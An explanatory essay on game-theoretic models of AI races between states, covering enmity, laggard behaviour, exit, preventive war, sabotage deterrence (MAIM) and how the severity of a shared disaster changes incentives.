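In this model, a state can be more dangerous when it is behind a hostile rival than when the two are level, because it has to use everything it knows to produce a version that might win. If it catches up, it can build an equally powerful version with some knowledge to spare, and the chance of disaster falls. Stafford and colleagues compare the state that is behind to a runner who is close enough to win by cutting corners.

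The laggard is tempted to act instead of waiting only if it both fears losing, which requires high enmity (e), and has a reasonable chance that its less advanced technology will work. The draft measures this temptation as e(1 − σ₁), where σ₁ is the chance that a version of level-1 power fails harmlessly. When this product is above a threshold, a race with a leader and a laggard is riskier than a tie. When it is somewhat lower, the laggard waits and the tie is riskier. When it is very low, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

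The size of the difference in risk between a gap and a tie also matters. In the draft's example for this result, full deployment has an 11% chance of disaster, partial deployment has a 1% chance, and states learn slowly. Suppose the weaker version fails harmlessly 86% of the time. With enmity at 0.9, the overall risk is about 41% if one state is behind and 7% if the two are tied. With enmity at 0.7, the laggard waits and the risk is about 7% in both cases, though very slightly higher in a tie.

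The formal result also requires that full deployment be moderately risky. If it were very dangerous, even a desperate laggard would wait, and if it were nearly safe, tied states would deploy fully too. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with more than two states and when no knowledge level is completely safe. The two main results also hold in examples where an accident harms only the state that caused it.

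Behavioural evidence about laggards is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* links falling behind to unsafe choices, but the link comes from exploratory analyses, and each participant's accidents harmed only that participant. The experiment also did not test whether a capable laggard is more dangerous than a hopeless one.

Stafford and colleagues think third countries may do better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying, than to help the laggard catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. The result seems to support the last two policies, but they caution that helping a weak laggard might only make it capable enough to gamble. Stafford and Trager examine one reward for restraint in *IAEA Solution* (2022), where a leader shares some technology in return.

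### What changes from the basic model

The harm from enmity survives in both models, with or without luck and with or without the option to wait.

The finding that public information makes a race more dangerous is less robust. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the best performer is certain to win, and the result reverses for less decisive races. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cannot settle the question because the states in its model always know each other's position.

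In the table for the model with luck, a wider lead means more safety, but the option to wait can reverse this. In the basic model, only the gap between the two players matters, so evenly matched players are as reckless when both are very capable as when both are weak. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state's own knowledge also matters, because it makes a version of any given power safer to use. A state that catches up therefore has a better option than it had before. The laggard can also win by gambling now, whereas in the basic model with public information the leader always cuts its safety just enough to prevent that.

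The new result about safer technology depends on the kind of improvement. In the basic model with public information, average risk falls if safety requires less sacrifice across the board (a higher μ). The improvement in *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies only to the most powerful version available, so it makes deploying that version more attractive relative to waiting or partial deployment.

This weakens the case that any increase in a national lead improves safety. If the United States and China were level and hostile, a modest American lead could turn China into a capable laggard with a reason to gamble, while a much larger lead might leave it with no gamble worth taking. Neither model gives a way to work out how many months of AI progress that larger lead would require.

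A state that waits in this model is still in the race, because it keeps learning at no cost and can deploy in any later period. Stafford and colleagues leave out races that end because the laggard gives up. They expect effort and corner-cutting in such a race to peak around the point where the laggard is about to quit.

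## What losing means for a state that cannot leave the race

A firm that falls too far behind in a race can leave it, and its owners' losses are limited. A government can also stop developing a technology, but its country remains exposed to whatever the winner does with that technology. How much a state fears losing therefore depends on who wins and how much power winning brings. A race model represents all of this with the enmity parameter, e.

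### How exit makes a race safer

The option to exit gives a losing firm a minimum payoff if there is no disaster. Suppose two firms in the basic model have an enmity of 0.9 and one leads by 0.2. A safe win by the leader is worth only 0.1 to the laggard, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.22, and the chance of disaster is 78%. If the losing firm can sell its business for 0.6 when there is no disaster, its effective enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to 50%.

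The laggard does even better if it sells at the start. While it competes, it expects 0.3, the sale price of 0.6 multiplied by the 50% chance that the leader's system is safe. If it leaves for good, the leader has no competitor and chooses total safety, so the laggard gets the full 0.6. The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include leaving the race, so these figures extend it.

Real firms may also leave because competing costs money, as in the patent race that Fudenberg and colleagues describe. When luck affects the result, a race becomes safer if even a distant laggard leaves. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.5 and m at 10, the chance of disaster was 15%, and it would fall to zero if the laggard left.

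A state could also gain from quitting. If it trails its rival by 0.2 and enmity is 0.9, its expected payoff is about 0.02 if it keeps racing and 0.1 if it withdraws and the leader becomes completely safe. But the leader has to believe the withdrawal is permanent. Unlike a firm that closes and loses its staff and equipment, a state that halts a programme still has the scientists and tax revenue to restart it. The gain also shrinks as enmity rises and disappears at an enmity of 1.

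### When losing is worse than a disaster

Enmity compares two losses:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's safe win) / (value of winning − value of a disaster).

A state prefers a shared disaster to losing only when e is above 1. Stafford and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, arguing that rival leaders might both prefer the other's global hegemony to the annihilation of both countries. In their model, if a laggard with e above 1 were otherwise sure to lose, it would deploy its technology however dangerous it was, because both victory and disaster would be better for it than defeat.

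Roussel and colleagues extend the basic model in the other direction by letting the harm from a disaster, but not the harm from losing, exceed the value of the prize. If winning has a payoff of 1, losing 0 and a disaster −3, enmity is only 0.25.

The results below apply the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity above 1 and do not come from their paper.

When both players know each other's capability, raising enmity above 1 has no effect on safety. At e = 1, the laggard is already willing to cut its safety to zero, so it cannot cut further at e = 2. The leader's safety therefore stays at Δ, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster is 80% at any enmity of 1 or more.

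When neither player knows any capability, more enmity keeps making the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a player's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. The player wins half the time anyway, and the cut makes each of those wins riskier, at a cost of ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/2, which gives the earlier formula without luck:

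s = μ/(2e), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

The calculation also works for values of e above 1. With μ at 1, safety is 0.5 at an enmity of 1 and 0.25 at an enmity of 2. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two players and the same μ.

| Average chance of disaster | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No one knows any capability** | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
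| **Each player knows its own** | 56% | 67% | 78% | 87% |
| **Everyone knows everything** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

With the numbers in this table, ignorance becomes more dangerous than public information once enmity passes 1.5, and more dangerous than private information once it passes 3. Players who know nothing still have safety to give up, and they give up more of it the more they fear losing.

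The limit under public information exists partly because luck plays no role. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with m at 5, the chance of disaster for two equally capable states would rise from 60% at an enmity of 1 to 80% at an enmity of 2, even though each knows the other's capability.

In the basic model, the laggard benefits when the leader is careful. When enmity is above 1, a more careful leader makes the laggard worse off, because a safe system means certain defeat. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 2, the laggard's expected payoff is −0.2 if both race and −1 if both choose total safety. The laggard would therefore reject a treaty that only made both sides more careful. It would also have no reason to share safety research with the leader, and some reason to sabotage the leader's precautions.

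Whether any government would prefer a disaster to defeat depends partly on what counts as a disaster. If it means human extinction, few people would prefer it, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. If it means an accident that leads to a worldwide ban on the technology, a government that feared conquest could easily prefer it. A ruler who expected to be overthrown after a defeat might also consider defeat worse than the population would.

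### The case that the winner could dominate

Governments worry that a rival will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority in technology and other areas for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes the usual route to it. AGI automates most labour, large numbers of AI systems speed up science and economic growth, and the country that controls them turns its wealth and technology into military superiority. If AI systems also improve their successors, a short lead could quickly become a long one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced American policy circles, concluded that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

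An advantage might also become permanent without self-improving AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, simulates how an early lead in AGI grows or fades. Each system a country deploys produces data for improving the next one, and the profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't match. In some simulations, rivals copy the technology and catch up, but in others these feedbacks pass a critical threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

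The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not which one AGI would bring. Even so, RAND finds that a lagging state gains far more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. A government that believed this would have a reason to hurry long before anyone had built AGI.

The military version of the argument is more speculative. According to The Washington Times (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre told a US Senate committee that the first country to build AGI might gain a "decisive wonder weapon". Such a weapon would make losing much worse, because the loser would have little time to respond.

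### Why a lead might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might defeat countries that have only today's systems, but they doubt that it would defeat a rival whose AI is slightly less advanced. If progress comes in many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on whether any country could get that far ahead.

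Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that one state could keep a lead long enough to dominate the others. Advancing the frontier may become more expensive with each step, while a follower can train its own system on the leader's outputs. States can also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale whose top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that still fell behind might resort to sabotage or a military strike. Rapid self-improvement could produce a longer lead, but it would also raise the chance that the leading country lost control of its AI, in which case no government would dominate the others.

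These arguments suggest that domination is less likely, but they do less to reduce the fear of it. Losing is still unbearable for a laggard that can escape domination only by sabotage or attack. If the leader loses control of its AI, the laggard may be no better off.

The paper uses four payoff tables to show how its arguments change the game. These tables can be combined into one that lists the payoff to a single state. Only the ranking of the numbers is meant to matter.

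| | Case for racing | Dangers counted | Domination doubted | Cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Only this state races** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. Doubts about domination lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, so racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back. It is still better if the rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last column, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks.

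The bottom row never changes, although the same doubts should raise it, because the loser has less to fear if the winner can't dominate. If the loser's payoff rose above 1, holding back would be the best choice even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and argue that such certainty is unrealistic.

### What nuclear weapons still protect

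A state with nuclear weapons may be able to lose an AI race without being conquered. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to those of South Korea, China and the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power was committed to defending it. Now it is very dangerous to invade because it can destroy some of an attacker's cities. It would still be dangerous to invade if AGI made another country's economy many times larger.

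To escape nuclear retaliation, the winner would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the loser's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The loser could also add decoys.

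A missile shield would face similar problems, and it would not stop a bomb that arrived by other means. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. An adversary could also smuggle small bombs into the winner's cities before a war.

Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about what is at stake, and a state usually cares most about its own survival.

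This protection is incomplete. Better targeting could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent considers less than vital, and Fearon discusses how it might help a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A winner that could shut down an opponent's military communications might also gain a large short-term advantage in conventional war. States that feared for their nuclear forces would probably expand them or put them on higher alert, which would create new dangers. Most importantly, the argument does not apply to a country that has no nuclear weapons and no protector. It also rests on reasoning about what AI could not do, since there is no evidence yet from an AGI.

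### How long it takes to turn AI into power

The winner would also have to put its AI to use, which could give the loser time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Military strength still depends on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

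Fearon gives the example of an AGI that designs an excellent drone swarm. The country still has to build the factories, and its armed forces have to decide how to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", and some attempts to turn it into power could fail.

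These delays make losing less final if the laggard can still follow. If the leader's advantage grows faster than its armed forces can absorb it, as in RAND's more extreme simulations, a delay might only postpone the result.

What governments believe about losing may affect the race more than the truth does, because they make choices about safety before anyone can observe what the winner can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Exercises are weak evidence about real crises, but the behaviour fits the model, in which a greater fear of losing leads to less caution.

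A state can try to reduce that fear by preparing to lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drive an all-out race. It recommends that the United States, whether or not it finishes first, make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the basic model, this lowers America's enmity. But if America is ahead and both sides know it, the Chinese government's enmity, not America's, limits safety, and American preparations could raise China's enmity if they looked like preparations for an attack.

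### Losing to an ally, a rival or a conqueror

A state's enmity depends on its rival, because the same state can face very different losses depending on who wins. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build a new weapon before the United States does, while Russia might.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. The other values in the next table are also invented. The last two columns give the chance of disaster in the basic model, one with a known lead of 0.2 and the other with unknown capabilities and μ at 1.

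| Winner | Value of losing | e | Known lead | Unknown capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ally** | 90 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Rival that bargains** | 50 | 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| **Conqueror** | −50 | 1.5 | 80% | 67% |

A state that loses to an ally gives up some prestige and business, but it may still share in the benefits. A rival that bargains might demand trade concessions or a larger sphere of influence, while leaving the loser's government in place. Nuclear weapons make this outcome more likely, because they let the loser refuse the worst demands. A conqueror takes away the loser's control over its own affairs, and enmity could then exceed 1.

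A state rarely knows in advance what losing will mean. If it puts the chance of conquest at 10% and otherwise expects a bargain, its enmity is 0.6, and the chance of disaster when capabilities are unknown is 17%. If it thinks conquest is as likely as a bargain, its enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A credible promise of restraint from the leading state could reduce the fear of conquest, and *Against racing to AGI* lists the lack of such a promise as a reason a state might start a preventive war.

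Weaker states can do something close to exiting by leaving the race to a powerful ally and depending on it for protection. With one fewer competitor, the race is usually safer in the basic model. Relying on an ally also limits the weaker state's loss, but only if the ally wins and keeps its commitments. If the ally's rival wins, a sheltered state without nuclear weapons may be more exposed than its protector. It could therefore have an interest in a faster race even though it is not competing.

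CNAS advises the United States to offer other countries AGI services that are compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily limiting their sovereign choices. An ally that expected such terms of protection would have less reason to start its own programme. The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them, so their closest substitute is a nuclear force that could survive a first strike.

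## Attacking a rival instead of outrunning it

A government that expects to lose an AI race, and to suffer badly for it, can try to stop the likely winner. Race models usually leave this option out. In the basic model a state chooses only how careful to be, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the two states can only race or pause. A real state could hack a rival's data centres, sabotage its power supply, threaten its researchers or fire missiles at its chip factories. Karl Mueller of RAND lists such methods in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, and notes that states have used or considered nearly all of them against other countries' weapons programmes.

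Attacks of this kind are preventive: the attacker strikes now because it expects to be in a weaker position later.

### Why war needs explaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) builds its theory on the fact that war destroys things both sides could have kept. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and A would win a war with probability p. Fighting destroys value worth c_A to A and c_B to B. A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B, so both prefer to war any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. If A has a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than war for both.

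A theory of war between rational states must therefore explain why they fail to agree on such a division. Fearon finds two main reasons. A state may know more than its rival about its own strength or resolve, and have a reason to exaggerate. Or the states may find a good bargain that at least one of them would later break, because no higher authority enforces agreements. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

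### A promise the leader cannot make

Suppose a leader and a laggard divide benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. The laggard would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next year, when the leader's AI system will be ready. War reduces each side's payoff by 15, and the winner takes all the remaining benefits.

If the laggard attacks now, it expects 45 (60% of 100, minus 15). If it waits, the leader can give it at most all 10 available this year. A war next year would be worth −6 to the laggard (10% of 90, minus 15), so the leader could then demand everything and the laggard would give in.

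| | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 45 | 25 |
| **Peace, with the leader free to demand more later** | 10 | 90 |
| **Equal shares for ten years** | 50 | 50 |

Both states prefer equal shares to war, and the leader would promise equal shares to avoid an attack. But once its system works, it can take 90 over the next nine years instead of 45. The laggard knows this, so it attacks. This is known as the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot commit to not using its future power.

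In Fearon's own version the states bargain forever, and each period is worth δ times as much to them as the one before. The laggard attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning a war before and after its rise, and c is the laggard's cost of war. (The formula applies as long as the leader still has to leave the laggard something.) A large shift in power makes an attack more likely, and a costly war makes it less likely. In the ten-year example, the laggard would accept peace if war cost it more than 50.

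The laggard in these examples fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not an invasion by the leader. It also doesn't misjudge the leader's intentions, since both states know everything about each other. Fearon sees some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders risked war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise later. He doubts that this logic caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

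A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A state leading in AI might share technology for the same reason.

### Striking on suspicion

The discussion so far has assumed that the laggard knows about the leader's programme. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if everyone could see a state's military investments, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from making investments that would provoke one. In their account, war results from investments that a state might be able to hide.

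In the ten-year example, suppose that without an AI programme the leader gets 4 a year and the laggard 6. Not starting a programme is then worth 40 to the leader over the ten years. If the leader starts one, it expects 25 if the laggard detects it and attacks, and 94 if the laggard doesn't notice. The threat of attack therefore deters the leader only if the chance of detection is above about 78%.

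The laggard might attack a state that has no programme. Waiting gives it a payoff of 60 if there is no programme and 6 if there is one, while war gives it 45 either way. It attacks once it thinks the chance of a programme is above about 28%, so it could well be wrong. If fighting took 5 off its payoff instead of 15, it would attack at a 10% chance. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

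In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe add time to the problem. One state can invest in nuclear weapons while another observes its progress imperfectly. If they have no deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Progress and discovery both depend partly on chance, so the model produces states acquiring the bomb by surprise, crises over suspected progress, and wars that may be mistaken.

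Efforts to stop a programme can also backfire. Sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to strike may discourage some states and encourage others, according to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the theory, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Sabotage could encourage a state by making a programme less dangerous to start, since a rival that can delay the programme has less need to bomb it.

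In later work, Bas and Coe find that states can make a deal to stop a programme only if costly conflict would otherwise occur. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If AI follows the same pattern, the leading state might reject limits until its rival is nearly ready to attack.

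Civilian status has not always protected nuclear programmes from attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes in its introduction, and notes that many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. AI data centres are mostly civilian too. But the strikes usually targeted states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them.

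### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument that sabotage could produce restraint comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

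MAIM uses the commitment problem to keep the peace. The leader stops before finishing because it knows that its rival cannot safely let it finish. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on how sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

Deterrence works only if the rival can tell what the leader is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide. But satellite images of a data centre cannot show what is running inside it. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that signals visible from outside are enough to distinguish civilian from military computing, or authorized from unauthorized work. Hendrycks and his co-authors also count on espionage, which could reveal more. In the example above,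 espionage would have to succeed nearly four times out of five for deterrence to work.

States also need to know which action would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. That may happen gradually, with no clear point at which a company crosses the threshold. A vague threshold could make a cautious leader stop early, but it could also lead a rival to strike too soon or a leader to test how far it can go.

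Even a well-timed attack might achieve little if the leader has spread its computing over many sites. Mueller recommends such redundancy, including among allies, to make attacks unattractive. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would serve the same purpose. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman suggest, however, that an attacker might settle for destroying just enough to erase the leader's lead.

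Escalation is the most serious danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it hard to imagine that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage can start well below war, with covert cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman add that a state might expect even a limited military attack to stay limited. If the victim can't tell who attacked, it may not retaliate, but that also makes sabotage more tempting and harder to deter.

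In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend deterrence partly by arguing that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use" superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building such trust.

### Fearon's own view of AI

In his 2025 chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks the danger of another country building AGI first justifies neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive attack, even though his theory of preventive war could be read as predicting conflict over AI. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting whichever country loses the race.

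In terms of his 1995 model, nuclear weapons limit how far the laggard's bargaining position can fall. If the laggard in the ten-year example could keep 5 a year whatever the leader built, peace would be worth 50 to it and war 45, so it would not attack. The leader's nuclear weapons would also raise the cost of war far above 15.

Fearon criticizes arguments in which AGI has almost unlimited powers. If it could do anything physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

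He thinks a leader would probably not plan a nuclear first strike, even if AI made one more likely to succeed. He sees a greater risk of war in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first. Outside such crises, he worries more about terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, a danger that the United States and China both have an interest in limiting.

Mueller's chapter makes Fearon's conclusion less reassuring, because peace depends on what leaders believe AI can do, and they may believe in a decisive weapon that does not exist. They may also expect too little of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but may lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Mueller adds that China might prefer to follow the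 United States and copy its work, in which case an attack would destroy something China wanted to use.

### Can a leader reassure its rival?

Patell and Guest model preventive war over AI directly. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal about its intentions, and B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, in which each side loses c. If B does nothing, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, and an aggressive A gains V_D.

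With these payoffs, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A will use its advantage is above c/V_B. If B would lose 10 from conflict and 50 from domination, the threshold is 20%. A could therefore prevent the attack by lowering B's estimate from 30% to 15%, without proving that it is harmless.

A can reassure B by accepting a penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise. The penalty has to be at least V_D. If domination is worth 40 to an aggressive A, a penalty of 30 is too small, because A would still make the promise, wait and then break it. Money that A spends whether or not it keeps the promise doesn't reassure B either, because an aggressive state would also spend it to avoid an attack.

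Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise may be far too small. A state that dominated all others might not care about its reputation, and a restrained government might give way to an aggressive one. Patell and Guest therefore discuss speculative devices, such as missiles that disable themselves in a rival's airspace and a mechanism that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike. Both would need reliable verification. They think the United States would find it difficult to make a credible promise if rivals were certain that it would gain the advantage and want to abuse it, but much easier if rivals had doubts.

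### What fear of attack does to safety

The game by Patell and Guest has a preventive attack but no choice of safety. A small calculation can add one.

Suppose six more months of testing would lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to 5%. A safe system is worth 100 to the leader, while a disaster or a successful attack leaves it with nothing. If nobody threatens an attack, testing is worth 95 and finishing immediately is worth 80. If each month of testing carries a 5% chance of a successful attack, the leader has only a 74% chance of getting through all six months, and testing is worth about 70. The leader then rushes even if no rival could overtake it. Testing is better only if the monthly risk is below about 2.8%.

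If a rival waits to attack until the leader seems close to success, as in Bas and Coe's theory, the final stage is the most dangerous time for the leader to be slow. The threat of attack may still hold back a leader that has not reached that stage, and the leader could use the delay for safety research. A leader that has passed that point has reason to hurry or to hide its progress. Secrecy lowers the risk of attack but makes outside checks harder. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because it shortens the uncertain period before AGI. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself leads developers to cut corners.

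The threat would work differently if only careless projects faced attack. Brundage would reserve force for extreme cases in which a state violated well-defined safety and security standards. If finishing immediately carried a 30% chance of attack and testing carried none, finishing immediately would be worth 56 to the leader and testing 95. But such a threat works only if the attacker wants the leader to be safe. As the previous section showed, a laggard with an enmity above 1 is worse off when the leader is careful, so it would have more reason to attack a safe project than a reckless one.

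The basic model also shows when a laggard would rather attack than race. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)Δ/e, where e is enmity and Δ is the leader's lead. Suppose an attack has a net payoff of 0.1 for the laggard. If the lead is 0.2, the laggard attacks when enmity is above about 0.67. The leader can't prevent this by taking more precautions, because the laggard would overtake it if its safety level rose above Δ/e.

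With a lead of 0.5, the laggard attacks only if enmity is above about 0.83, because a leader that is further ahead can be safer without losing the race. This assumes the lead has no effect on enmity. If a wider lead makes domination more likely, enmity rises with the lead, and the laggard may attack just when the leader is far enough ahead to be careful.

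## When a disaster falls on both sides

A leading state that fears an attack may hurry, but fear of an accident might slow it down. In the basic model, an accident ruins both players, whoever caused it. Three recent models of AI races between states differ on whether a worse disaster would make both states more careful. In one, mutual restraint is stable if the disaster would be severe enough. In another, the prospect of a severe disaster can lead a state to hold back even while its rival races. In the third, the disaster's severity has no effect. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether a state that races makes a disaster more likely when its rival is already racing.

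### Private and shared accidents

A torpedo that explodes inside a submarine kills the crew. This is a private accident, because the state that built the torpedo bears the loss and its rival may even benefit. A shared disaster harms both sides. For example, a warning system that mistakes a harmless signal for incoming missiles can start a war that devastates both countries, including the one whose equipment worked. An AI system that nobody controls could also cause a shared disaster, harming every country, including those that never tried to build one.

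Many accidents cause both private and shared harm. A cyberweapon that escaped might do most of its damage in the country that made it and then spread abroad. The two kinds of harm affect a state's decision differently, because a careful state avoids the private harm from its own accidents but may still suffer a disaster that its rival causes.

Suppose racing adds 4 units to a state's expected prize and 5 percentage points to the chance of a shared disaster. If the state would lose 50 units in a disaster, racing adds an expected loss of 2.5, which is less than 4, so the state races. If it would lose 100, the added expected loss is 5, so the state holds back. The state switches from racing to holding back when the loss from a disaster passes 80 units.

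If the rival is racing anyway, and a disaster is just as likely when this state holds back, then racing adds nothing to the risk. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't deter the state from racing, however severe the disaster would be.

| Net gain from racing | Disaster costs 50 | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing adds 5 points of risk** | 1.5 | −1 | −46 |
| **Racing adds no risk** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

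The risk of a private accident can deter a state from racing even in the bottom row. If racing brings a 5% chance of an accident that lowers only that state's payoff by 100, the state loses 5 on average, whatever the rival does.

### A disaster that makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between a normal and an accelerated pace. It is a RAND report checked by two named reviewers, not a journal article. In the model, exactly one country will build AGI. The two are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

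Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of shared loss.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the normal pace** | 60 | 60 |
| **Only this country accelerates** | 66 | 51 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 35 |
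| **Only the rival accelerates** | 34 | 19 |

With a shared cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 25 it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost,

where A and B are the values of being first and second, and x is the careful country's chance of being first against a rival that accelerates. The left side is what a country gains in expected prize by accelerating, which is 16 in this example. The disaster therefore doesn't have to cost more than the whole difference between first and second place, which is 80 here.

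The bottom two rows show the limit of this result. If the rival accelerates, accelerating as well is worth 16 more than holding back, whether the shared cost is 10, 25 or 1,000. The rival has already imposed the full cost by accelerating, so this country can't avoid any of it by holding back.

A larger disaster still helps, because a country needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. In this game, a country should hold back if it is more confident that its rival will do the same than 16 divided by the shared cost. The threshold is 64% if the cost is 25, but only 16% if the cost is 100. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that both governments need to recognize the danger and be able to verify what the other is doing. Verification is also required in their version of the game played over time.

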